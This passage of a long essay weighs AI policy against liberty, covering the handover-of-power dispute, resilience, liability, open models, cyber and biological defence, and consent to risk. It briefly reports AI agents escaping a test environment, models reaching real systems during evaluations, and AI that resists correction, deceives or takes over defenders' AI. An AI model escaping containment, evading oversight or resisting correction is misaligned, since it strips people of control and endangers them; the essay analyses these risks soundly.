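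In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated the moderate or severe ones more favourably than average, so training models to please people might make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely see what people did afterwards. The rise may also reflect only a change in who submits ratings. They accept, too, that relying on a tool need not be a loss, since someone who uses satellite navigation can still go where they want without learning to steer by the stars.

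The best objection to the wider fear that AI will reduce freedom is that people delegate decisions to doctors and pilots all the time, and choosing to delegate is an exercise of freedom. The fear depends on people being unable to take decisions back, because they have lost the skill, because rivals would overtake them, or because they never chose to delegate in the first place, as with the people who received Robodebt notices.

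### The dispute of November 2026

In November the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far this delegation should go. On 25 November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on views inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei has always supported human control and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

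Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Axios that the idea of a handover is extremely common among AI safety researchers, though not all of them welcome it. The reported consensus did not distinguish between expecting a handover and recommending one. Anthropic's competitors also had a commercial reason to spread the story, a week after Anthropic's record stock market debut.

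Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called the claim absurd and wrote that people should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He argued that supporters of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions since ancient times, and that even if they were right, this would not justify autocracy or government by AI. His principle also applies to restraining AI, since a council that could bomb countries outside its treaty would offer security without those countries' consent.

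He distinguished governing people from automating a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but that society may want to limit it where it threatens jobs or lets AI build its own successors unsupervised. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful, but it depends on more than the kind of work a machine does. Robodebt automated a calculation, and it produced legal demands for money. A better test is whether the decision binds people who did not choose the machine, and whether they can get a human with authority to reverse it. A chatbot that drafts a tax return is performing a task for its user, while one that decides who must pay a penalty is governing. Automating many tasks one after another can also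 amount to governing, if eventually nobody in a ministry understands how it reaches decisions.

The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address some of his earlier remarks. In February he said people should want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake, which could refer to tasks such as surgery. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and order humans around. He wasn't recommending this, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with humans making the political decisions.

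The blogger thezvi accepts that Amodei consistently opposes handing control to AI, but argues that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan to prevent it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to use trusted AI to monitor and control other AI. thezvi objects that this would work only if someone capped the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do, and concludes that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence. A company can sincerely oppose handing over control and still let AI make more decisions each year, because a competitor will if it doesn't.

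Protecting people from coups may require giving AI some authority, because a model that refuses to help a would-be dictator has to judge whose power is legitimate. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who worries that the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character may give Claude a mandate to make such judgements. A model that obeyed every order would not need to make them, but it would be much more useful to a tyrant. A narrow set of refusals that a legislature had debated and published might be a reasonable compromise.

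### How AI could make people freer

Supporters of rapid development can argue that these fears overlook how unfree most people already are. Illness, poverty and ignorance restrict lives more than most laws do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although mostly about dangers, says that advanced AI could greatly extend healthy life and produce enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. If freedom means having real options, as Sen argues, few political reforms could expand it as much. Someone who no longer had to work for a living could leave a bad employer, or speak out without fear of dismissal.

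AI could also make knowledge and expert help much cheaper. A person facing a wrongful demand from the state often cannot afford a lawyer. An AI assistant that could read the law, check the figures and draft an appeal might have helped many victims of Robodebt. The technology that lets officials watch the public could also help citizens monitor officials, for example by searching public contracts for corruption or finding the important clause in a thousand-page bill.

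AI might improve democracy. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds support in the literature for using AI to build consensus and help people take part in government, though it also warns of surveillance and concentrated power. In a 2024 experiment it cites, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI mediator write statements of common ground for groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediator could not impose anything. Goldstein and Salib would likewise limit even a superintelligence to proposing policies and defending them in public like anyone else.

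Refusals by the people AI might replace were never a very dependable safeguard. In 1920 the German army's commanders would not fight the troops behind Kapp's coup, and the elected government had to flee Berlin before a general strike defeated the coup. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the authorities imprisoned him and the army went in under other officers. Well-designed military AI that refused illegal orders might protect citizens better than frightened soldiers do, if the government could not secretly change it.

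Goldstein and Salib add that people have predicted this kind of disaster before. Marx saw wages falling and capital concentrating, and expected a crisis, but liberal countries built welfare states and workers became far richer. The precedent is encouraging, though workers won many of those gains by striking and voting when factories and armies needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would take away much of that bargaining power.

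Health and wealth can also grow without political liberty. Qatar's citizens are rich and live long lives, but they cannot vote out their emir. Many people might accept this arrangement, and someone dying of an incurable disease would have good reason to. But they would have no protection if the ruler changed his mind. A few companies could provide everyone with better medicine and cheaper goods while keeping control of their AI systems. To protect themselves against the state, however, citizens would need AI about as capable as the government's.

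## Defences that do not depend on restricting AI

Some people would rather make society harder to damage than limit what AI companies build. They want better-protected computers, faster vaccine development and laws that make careless companies pay for the harm they cause, so that a dangerous AI system, or a person misusing one, could do less damage. The better these defences work, the less governments need chip inspectors or lists of forbidden research.

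### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied much of the theory. In April 1979, four days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, he wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend taking risks. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes, which he thought would have blocked the steam engine.

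He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms, with resilience, which means overcoming them after they occur. People can imagine far more dangers than ever arrive, so a society that guarded against them all would use up the money and skill it needed for the real ones. But he thought that relying on resilience alone would overwhelm people's ability to respond. He would guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" threats and deal with the rest as they came.

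In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, according to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Vaccinating children against measles meets both conditions. When only one is met, he would still rely more on resilience, because a mistaken precaution can do more harm than good.

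Wildavsky's two tests give different results for superintelligence. The test in the book favours resilience, because experts can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably safe. But the letter makes an exception for the most dangerous evils, and extinction is surely one of those.

He also argued that wealth makes people safer because it gives them resources to recover. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed, he wrote, tens of thousands (most estimates are between 4,000 and 11,000). The comparison is a poor example of resilience because California had required builders to plan for earthquakes since the 1930s, which is anticipation. Most of the people who died in 1971 were in hospital buildings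 older than those rules.

Short also points out that backups make a system safer only if they don't fail together. If thousands of hospitals and banks relied on the same AI model, a single flaw could disable them all. Wildavsky saw the same danger in energy and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever came to dominate the industry.

### Putting protective inventions first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a way to get defences ready before the threat. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022. They included technologies that make a risky invention safer, technologies that limit the damage it does, and substitutes that remove the need for it.

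If a new weapon arrives ten years before any defence against it, and each undefended year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 40 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by four years lowers it to about 26 per cent. Delaying the weapon by four years would help exactly as much, but somebody would have to enforce the delay. If no defence is possible, only delaying the weapon helps.

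Many tools serve both attack and defence. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used frontier AI to search government code for weaknesses, and a pilot found hundreds of potential ones. An attacker with the same model and the same code could have found them too. The advantage to defenders therefore depends largely on finding weaknesses first and fixing them quickly.

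Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in a November 2023 essay responding to people who want all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves with little central power.

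This connects defence with freedom in a way that Wildavsky's theory does not, because people who can protect themselves have less reason to accept a powerful protector. But defence can also help tyrants, since a missile shield works as well for a dictator as for a democracy. Buterin partly answers this objection by preferring decentralised tools, though some defences, including most vaccines, need large companies or governments to produce them.

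### Liability and insurance

Liability law lets people build what they like but makes them pay for harm. Wildavsky favoured the older American rule, under which an injured person usually had to prove carelessness. He thought strict liability, which requires no such proof, had turned the courts into another regulator and wasted money on tiny gains in safety. Short doubts that the older system worked so well, since it did little to deter companies from causing injuries that appeared only years later.

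Several people or companies may share the blame for harm involving AI. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, suggests that liability should depend on who had control and who had a duty of care. Someone who deliberately used AI to attack would bear most of the liability. A business would be liable for giving an AI agent passwords with broad access and too little supervision, and the developer would be liable for defects it should have foreseen.

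The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $500 million, a hundredth of the expected damage.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer ran a risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate. In this example, the awards would have to average about $49.5 billion per release. If half of such releases led to a small accident first, each award would be about $99 billion, which the company could pay. If only one in a hundred did, each award would be almost $5 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. Weil's plan therefore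 depends on small accidents usually happening before disasters.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers could charge reckless companies more, which would discourage recklessness without a ban. But they would have to set prices with no past catastrophes to learn from, and their funds are limited too. American nuclear operators share a pool of about $16 billion for accidents, while the Japanese government's estimate of the Fukushima disaster's cost is roughly ten times that.

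### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and argued that people could keep control of it without drastic policies. They used fraudulent email to show the limits of making models safer. A request for a persuasive message often doesn't show whether the message is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check who is sending it and to how many people. Tests of a model by itself miss this context. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) therefore offers a method for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a whole country is.

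They now take rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation whose work will include looking for early signs of recursive self-improvement. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will still determine how fast society changes. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", with alignment as only one part of the portfolio.

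Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and with people who want to fit AI into today's institutions without changing them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they would investigate how to make the trials faster. They accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but reject preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself.

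This emphasis on slow institutions also creates a problem for their argument. If hospitals and ministries take years to adopt useful AI, they will probably be as slow to adopt defences against it. Criminals can start using a new tool the day it appears, without waiting for procurement. Resilience could therefore fall behind even if the wider economy changed as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

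### Howard's argument for open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an influential case against restricting access to models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, even a pen, will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore, he argues, let the public use only a filtered service, not the models themselves.

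The companies' own staff would still have the full version. They could study it, modify it and use it to build the next model faster, so their advantage would grow. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal the model, join the company or get onto the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world. Because people could pool their home computers to train a model, enforcement would eventually require monitoring everyone's computers.

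Howard would let everyone have the most powerful models because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect. He would have governments regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hold people liable for misusing a model. He argues that if criminals could make a pathogen with a desktop DNA printer, securing the printers would be a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

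Events in 2026, such as the private deal that restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations, support his worry about power. Other events that year count against his claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The agents that escaped at OpenAI in July did their damage from a closed test environment. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Regulating only the finished product would not have covered these cases.

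Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043. That estimate now looks far too low.

### What attackers have done with open models

Attackers are using open models, which Howard expected to help defenders most. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security firms wrote to test their clients' defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that a security company has tracked 10,848 services running such software. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian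 hackers have also retrained open models for intelligence work. Retraining a model is much easier when anyone can download its weights.

Closing open models would therefore make some attacks harder, but the illegal resellers show that it wouldn't stop them all. The comparison is also unfair to open models because it includes the successful attacks that victims report but misses the weaknesses that people quietly repair.

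The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is the best evidence so far for the resilience approach, but it covers only attacks that the agency noticed. Today's tools are easy to detect, and the agency warns that later ones may not be.

Stopping "nearly everything" may also not be enough if attacks become much easier to launch. If good practice stops 99 per cent of attempts but AI makes attempts 100 times as common, as many will succeed as would have without any defence before the increase.

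### Defending a country's computers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in remote services or public-facing applications. Much of the defence against such attacks therefore consists of replacing old software and weak passwords, which experts have recommended for decades.

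The UK government is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a five-year programme of automated defence, and £70 million on a centre for finding vulnerabilities. Attacks cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, so the two sums together are about 1 per cent of one year's losses. But companies have to pay for most of the repairs themselves, and the head of the NCSC says they have got away with cheap technology for too long.

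Ordinary people would notice fairly little, and nobody would have to wear a camera or register a computer. The agency advises websites to challenge suspected bots, limit how many requests an account can make and slow down sign-ups from disposable email addresses. These measures are a nuisance, especially for people who use such addresses to protect their privacy, and detailed logs record more of what visitors do.

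Speed is a bigger problem. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. If that continued, they would double about 15 times during Cyber Shield's five years. In December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time.

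Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the models' safeguards were off and that the test did not show they could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones. The reassuring finding about good practice applies to the cheap tools criminals had in the autumn, not to these models. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates for Chinese companies, attackers could have similar abilities during 2027. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to be able to isolate and restore damaged systems.

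AI could do some of this work, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks it currently helps attackers more. An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A defender's program works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business, so a person has to approve each step. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs suggests in Global Security Mag that organisations approve some low-risk repairs in advance, provided they can easily reverse them. That would speed up routine work but not the difficult decisions.

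### Defending against a new virus

Biology is harder because nobody can restore a dead person from a backup. Suppose an attacker uses AI to help design a virus that spreads through the air, and 100 people have caught it before anyone notices. If cases double every three days, as Covid cases did in many places early in 2020, the virus would reach everyone on Earth in about 79 days on simple arithmetic. (In reality it would slow down as it ran out of people to infect.)

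Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Moderna had settled on the design of its own vaccine within days, so trials and manufacturing took most of the time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days, but even that would be too late unless something else slowed the spread.

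Cleaner air might slow an outbreak enough. If filters, ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and good masks stretched the doubling time for cases to 14 days, there would be only about 14,000 cases after 100 days, compared with two million at a doubling time of seven days. Reaching 14 days would require cutting transmission by about 60 per cent, if each infection takes five days to cause the next.

It is uncertain whether lamps and filters can achieve that. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that 13 per cent of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in ordinary ones. Later trials in other schools were less successful, probably because children also infected each other on buses and at home.

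The vaccine fund asked for $3.5 billion for five years of work, while the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Cleaning the air in most of the world's buildings would cost far more than the vaccine research, but it would also reduce colds and flu in the meantime.

These measures intrude very little. Germicidal ceiling lamps work without identifying anyone in the room, and testing sewage can reveal an outbreak in a city without identifying who is infected. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what their customers request. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI could redesign known toxins to get past some of this screening. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, but it still missed some, so screening can't be the only defence.

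Without such preparations, a government facing a lethal virus would probably order people to stay at home, as most did in 2020. These preparations can therefore protect liberty during an emergency as well as before it. But buildings take years to refit, and few owners will pay to prevent an attack that may never happen.

### Where defence fails

The approach works badly when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Supporters can reply that software fixes are easy to copy. In October AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on. A single fix could protect all of those sites, though only once their owners installed it. People's bodies can't be fixed this way, so biological defence depends heavily on buildings and stockpiles.

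A more basic difficulty is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Wildavsky wanted small, scattered trials whose failures would make society as a whole stronger, which can't happen after an extinction. Bostrom's black balls are by definition inventions for which ordinary defences are inadequate. Defenders of resilience can answer that restrictions might fail too, and that a society which had relied on them would then have no other protection. Howard makes a similar point about leaving one organisation with technology that nobody else can match. The possibility that restrictions fail is a good reason to build defences even under a halt, but it doesn't show that defences would be enough without one.

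AI that resists correction is the hardest case, because it could search for gaps in the defences. It might also deceive or take over any AI the defenders use. Supporters of resilience can reply that even a hostile AI would have to act through computers, laboratories and people, so secure networks and rapid vaccines would limit what it could do. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents, which suggests AI still struggles with long tasks whose results are hard to check. That may leave more time to prepare, but the evidence covers only today's agents, not superintelligence.

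Buterin does not rely entirely on defence. In January 2025 he wrote that if liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running. But manufacturers would have to build this mechanism into chips beforehand, and it would not stop a dangerous model that could already run on ordinary computers.

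## Who may impose the risk, and who may forbid it

Good defences would limit the damage from a dangerous AI system, but somebody would still have to decide whether a company may build one. The calculations of how long to wait base that decision on total years of life. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon also needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. A policy that increases that total can still wrong the people it endangers or restricts.

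### Small risks and the harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. AI companies and their critics can both appeal to this principle, because a launch that goes well may harm nobody and one that goes badly could kill everyone. Mill also counted risk as grounds for interference, writing that an action leaves the province of liberty when it brings "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public.

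It is hard to say whether AI brings a definite risk, and even a known probability can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and no country would let a company do something certain to kill 8,000 people. But each person's risk of dying would be about the same as from driving 100 miles in the United States. Mill's principle doesn't determine which comparison to use. A risk of several per cent, which many AI researchers accept as realistic, seems to count as harm to others on either comparison.

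Mill was also wary of governments restricting people who have done nothing wrong. He thought the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. People can use poison for murder, for example, but also for innocent purposes. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale and proposed instead that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. For AI, this would suggest a register of large chip purchases instead of a ban. But a poison register works because a poisoner kills a few people and the police can then find him, whereas a chip register would be little use if the first offence killed everyone.

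### Compensation and fair exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. He found no natural cut-off. Forbidding any risk at all would rule out driving, while forbidding only actual injuries would let people play Russian roulette on strangers if the gun doesn't fire. One could allow risky acts if those responsible compensate their victims, but Nozick thought this fails for acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

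Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky act may owe compensation to the person they stop. Someone with epilepsy who is banned from driving is at a serious disadvantage, although he might never have caused an accident. The people who gain safety from the ban should therefore compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on others or use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process.

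Training the largest models seems closer to the dangerous manufacturing process, while a university laboratory that runs a few chips seems closer to the driver. Under a worldwide halt, Nozick's principle would therefore support compensation more strongly for the laboratory and for researchers who lost their careers than for the shareholders of the leading companies. This would be affordable, since even paying $200,000 a year to each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would cost $14 billion a year, a small fraction of what the companies spend.

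If a government halted AI development, nobody could compensate the patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. The government would have blocked a rescue, which is worse than failing to attempt one, just as stopping a lifeguard from entering the water is worse than not swimming out oneself. So the argument that continuing would have endangered everyone else is a better defence of the halt than the argument that the patients died of their diseases.

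The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to have others expose you to risk. He thinks this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Driving can qualify, because drivers endanger one another and all of them can get to work.

AI development is not obviously a fair exchange of risks and benefits. If a launch in California went wrong, a subsistence farmer in Niger would die along with the company's shareholders, but the farmer has no claim on the profits and cannot impose a similar risk on them. The exchange would be fairer if AI led to cheap medicines for everyone. A halt has to pass the same test. If every country stopped training large models and accepted the same inspections, each would lose something and gain protection from the others. The MIRI treaty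 is less fair because it gives the United States and China a veto over some inspections.

### Risk imposed at someone's discretion

Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argued in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that exposing people to risk can wrong them by subjecting them to unchecked power. This extends Pettit's idea of non-domination from the power to interfere with people to the power to endanger them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but legislatures and courts check that power by setting speed limits and taking away reckless drivers' licences. If nobody outside an AI company can stop a launch, the company dominates everyone it exposes to the risk, even if the launch harms nobody.

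Public rules and a right of appeal are the remedy, as they are for officials with unchecked power over researchers, but the timing differs. A company that officials wrongly stop can appeal afterwards and resume work, whereas people killed by a failed launch cannot, so they need their hearing before it happens. (Patients who die while a company appeals cannot be heard afterwards either, which is a good reason to make appeals quick.)

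### Why nobody can ask everyone

The most direct way to respect everyone's rights would be to ask for their consent. But some people would refuse any risk of extinction, and some with fatal diseases would refuse any halt to AI development. If only one person in a million objected, either policy would face about 8,000 vetoes.

Under a rule of unanimous consent, the outcome would depend on the default when people disagree. Companies would launch if everyone had to agree to stop them, and would never launch if they needed everyone's permission. Any workable procedure has to impose a decision on people who object to it, and can offer them at most a fair hearing and a chance to change the decision later.

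Elections let people remove those who decide, but the results show little about voters' views on any one issue. Democrats won back Congress in November 2026, yet a poll the month before found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Legislation can be more specific. According to Common Dreams, the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI.

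A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to study a question. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends on abortion law and recommended liberalising it. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed. An AI assembly could question Amodei and Yudkowsky before deciding. But its organisers would choose the experts, and governments could ignore its advice, so it would work better as preparation for a vote than as a replacement for one.

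### How much risk the public accepts

Surveys are quicker, and a few have asked people directly how much risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that Noetel helped to run. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

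These answers are much more cautious than the calculations of how long to wait. A fall of 4.5 percentage points over ten years is 0.45 points a year, which is less than the 0.75 Carlsmith thinks would justify a delay for the sake of people now alive, but more than the 0.1 he requires for the sake of civilisation. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of death removes 0.4 expected years, far less than the 20 they would gain. People who refuse may care about humanity's survival as well as their own, as Häggström expected. They may also doubt the promised benefits or find small probabilities hard to judge.

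The same survey found that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A 1 per cent risk is far higher than aviation allows, but if everyone who didn't reject that risk was willing to accept it, at least 44 per cent of respondents accepted it while also expecting AI to be as safe as aviation. So the survey is good evidence that people want caution, but it doesn't reliably show what limit they would set.

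American polls are mostly about policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between two policies at a time (margin of error 4.2 points).

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
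| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The wording probably raised support for the standards. Respondents were told that the standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all responsibility on users. Even so, in a separate question 82 per cent agreed that a company should have to demonstrate that it can control AI more intelligent than people before building it.

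In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported a temporary pause combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25 per cent opposed it. In the June poll, only 21 per cent chose a ban. The July escape at OpenAI may have changed some minds, but the format of the question also matters. Many people will support a ban if the only alternative is to oppose it, but prefer standards if those are also an option.

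Other polls show broad concern about AI but less agreement about how far to restrict it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow AI but not stop it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 33 per cent see a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 62 per cent see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it.

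The polls even disagree about whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35, although by Bostrom's reasoning older people have the most to gain from an early launch. AP-NORC, however, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

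### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators have set limits for other dangerous technologies. The AI estimates below, cited by Noetel, come from forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments.

| Case | What the figure covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear safety goal | Early death of an average person living near a plant, from a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million a year |
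| British nuclear target | An accident at a site that kills 100 or more people | At most 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Airliner design | A catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Air travel in practice | A passenger's death | 1 in 30 million per flight |
| AI, forecasters' estimates | A catastrophe by 2100 | 2 to 12 per cent |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, even a 2 per cent chance of it, spread equally over the years to 2100, would give each person about a 1 in 3,700 risk of death per year, more than 500 times the American nuclear safety goal.

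The size of the gap depends on which limit one borrows. Under the American goal for individuals, a regulator could accept a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of extinction. If the regulator instead allowed AI only as many expected deaths as the British target allows for an accident that kills 100 people, it could accept no more than a 1 in 8 trillion chance, which is far lower than the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Both are reasonable ways to extend limits that nobody designed for a disaster that kills everyone, yet their results differ by a factor of 4 million.

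Noetel's claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than aviation is even less exact. He compares the risk to five large airliners crashing every day, which presents a forecast of one possible disaster as a steady stream of deaths. Aviation's figure comes from millions of flights, and nuclear engineers can at least test pumps and valves, but superintelligence has no comparable record. The danger from AI may also be concentrated in a few years, and refusing AI would leave people exposed to diseases it might cure.

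How much risk is acceptable also depends on consent. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them. People can decline to fly, but they can't opt out of a world with superintelligence, so AI arguably needs a stricter risk limit than aviation.

AI has no publicly agreed limit on risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this lets developers present unverifiable thresholds as if they met established safety standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had consulted the public about acceptable risk, and gave it a score of zero on that criterion.

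### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, four American non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a court in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

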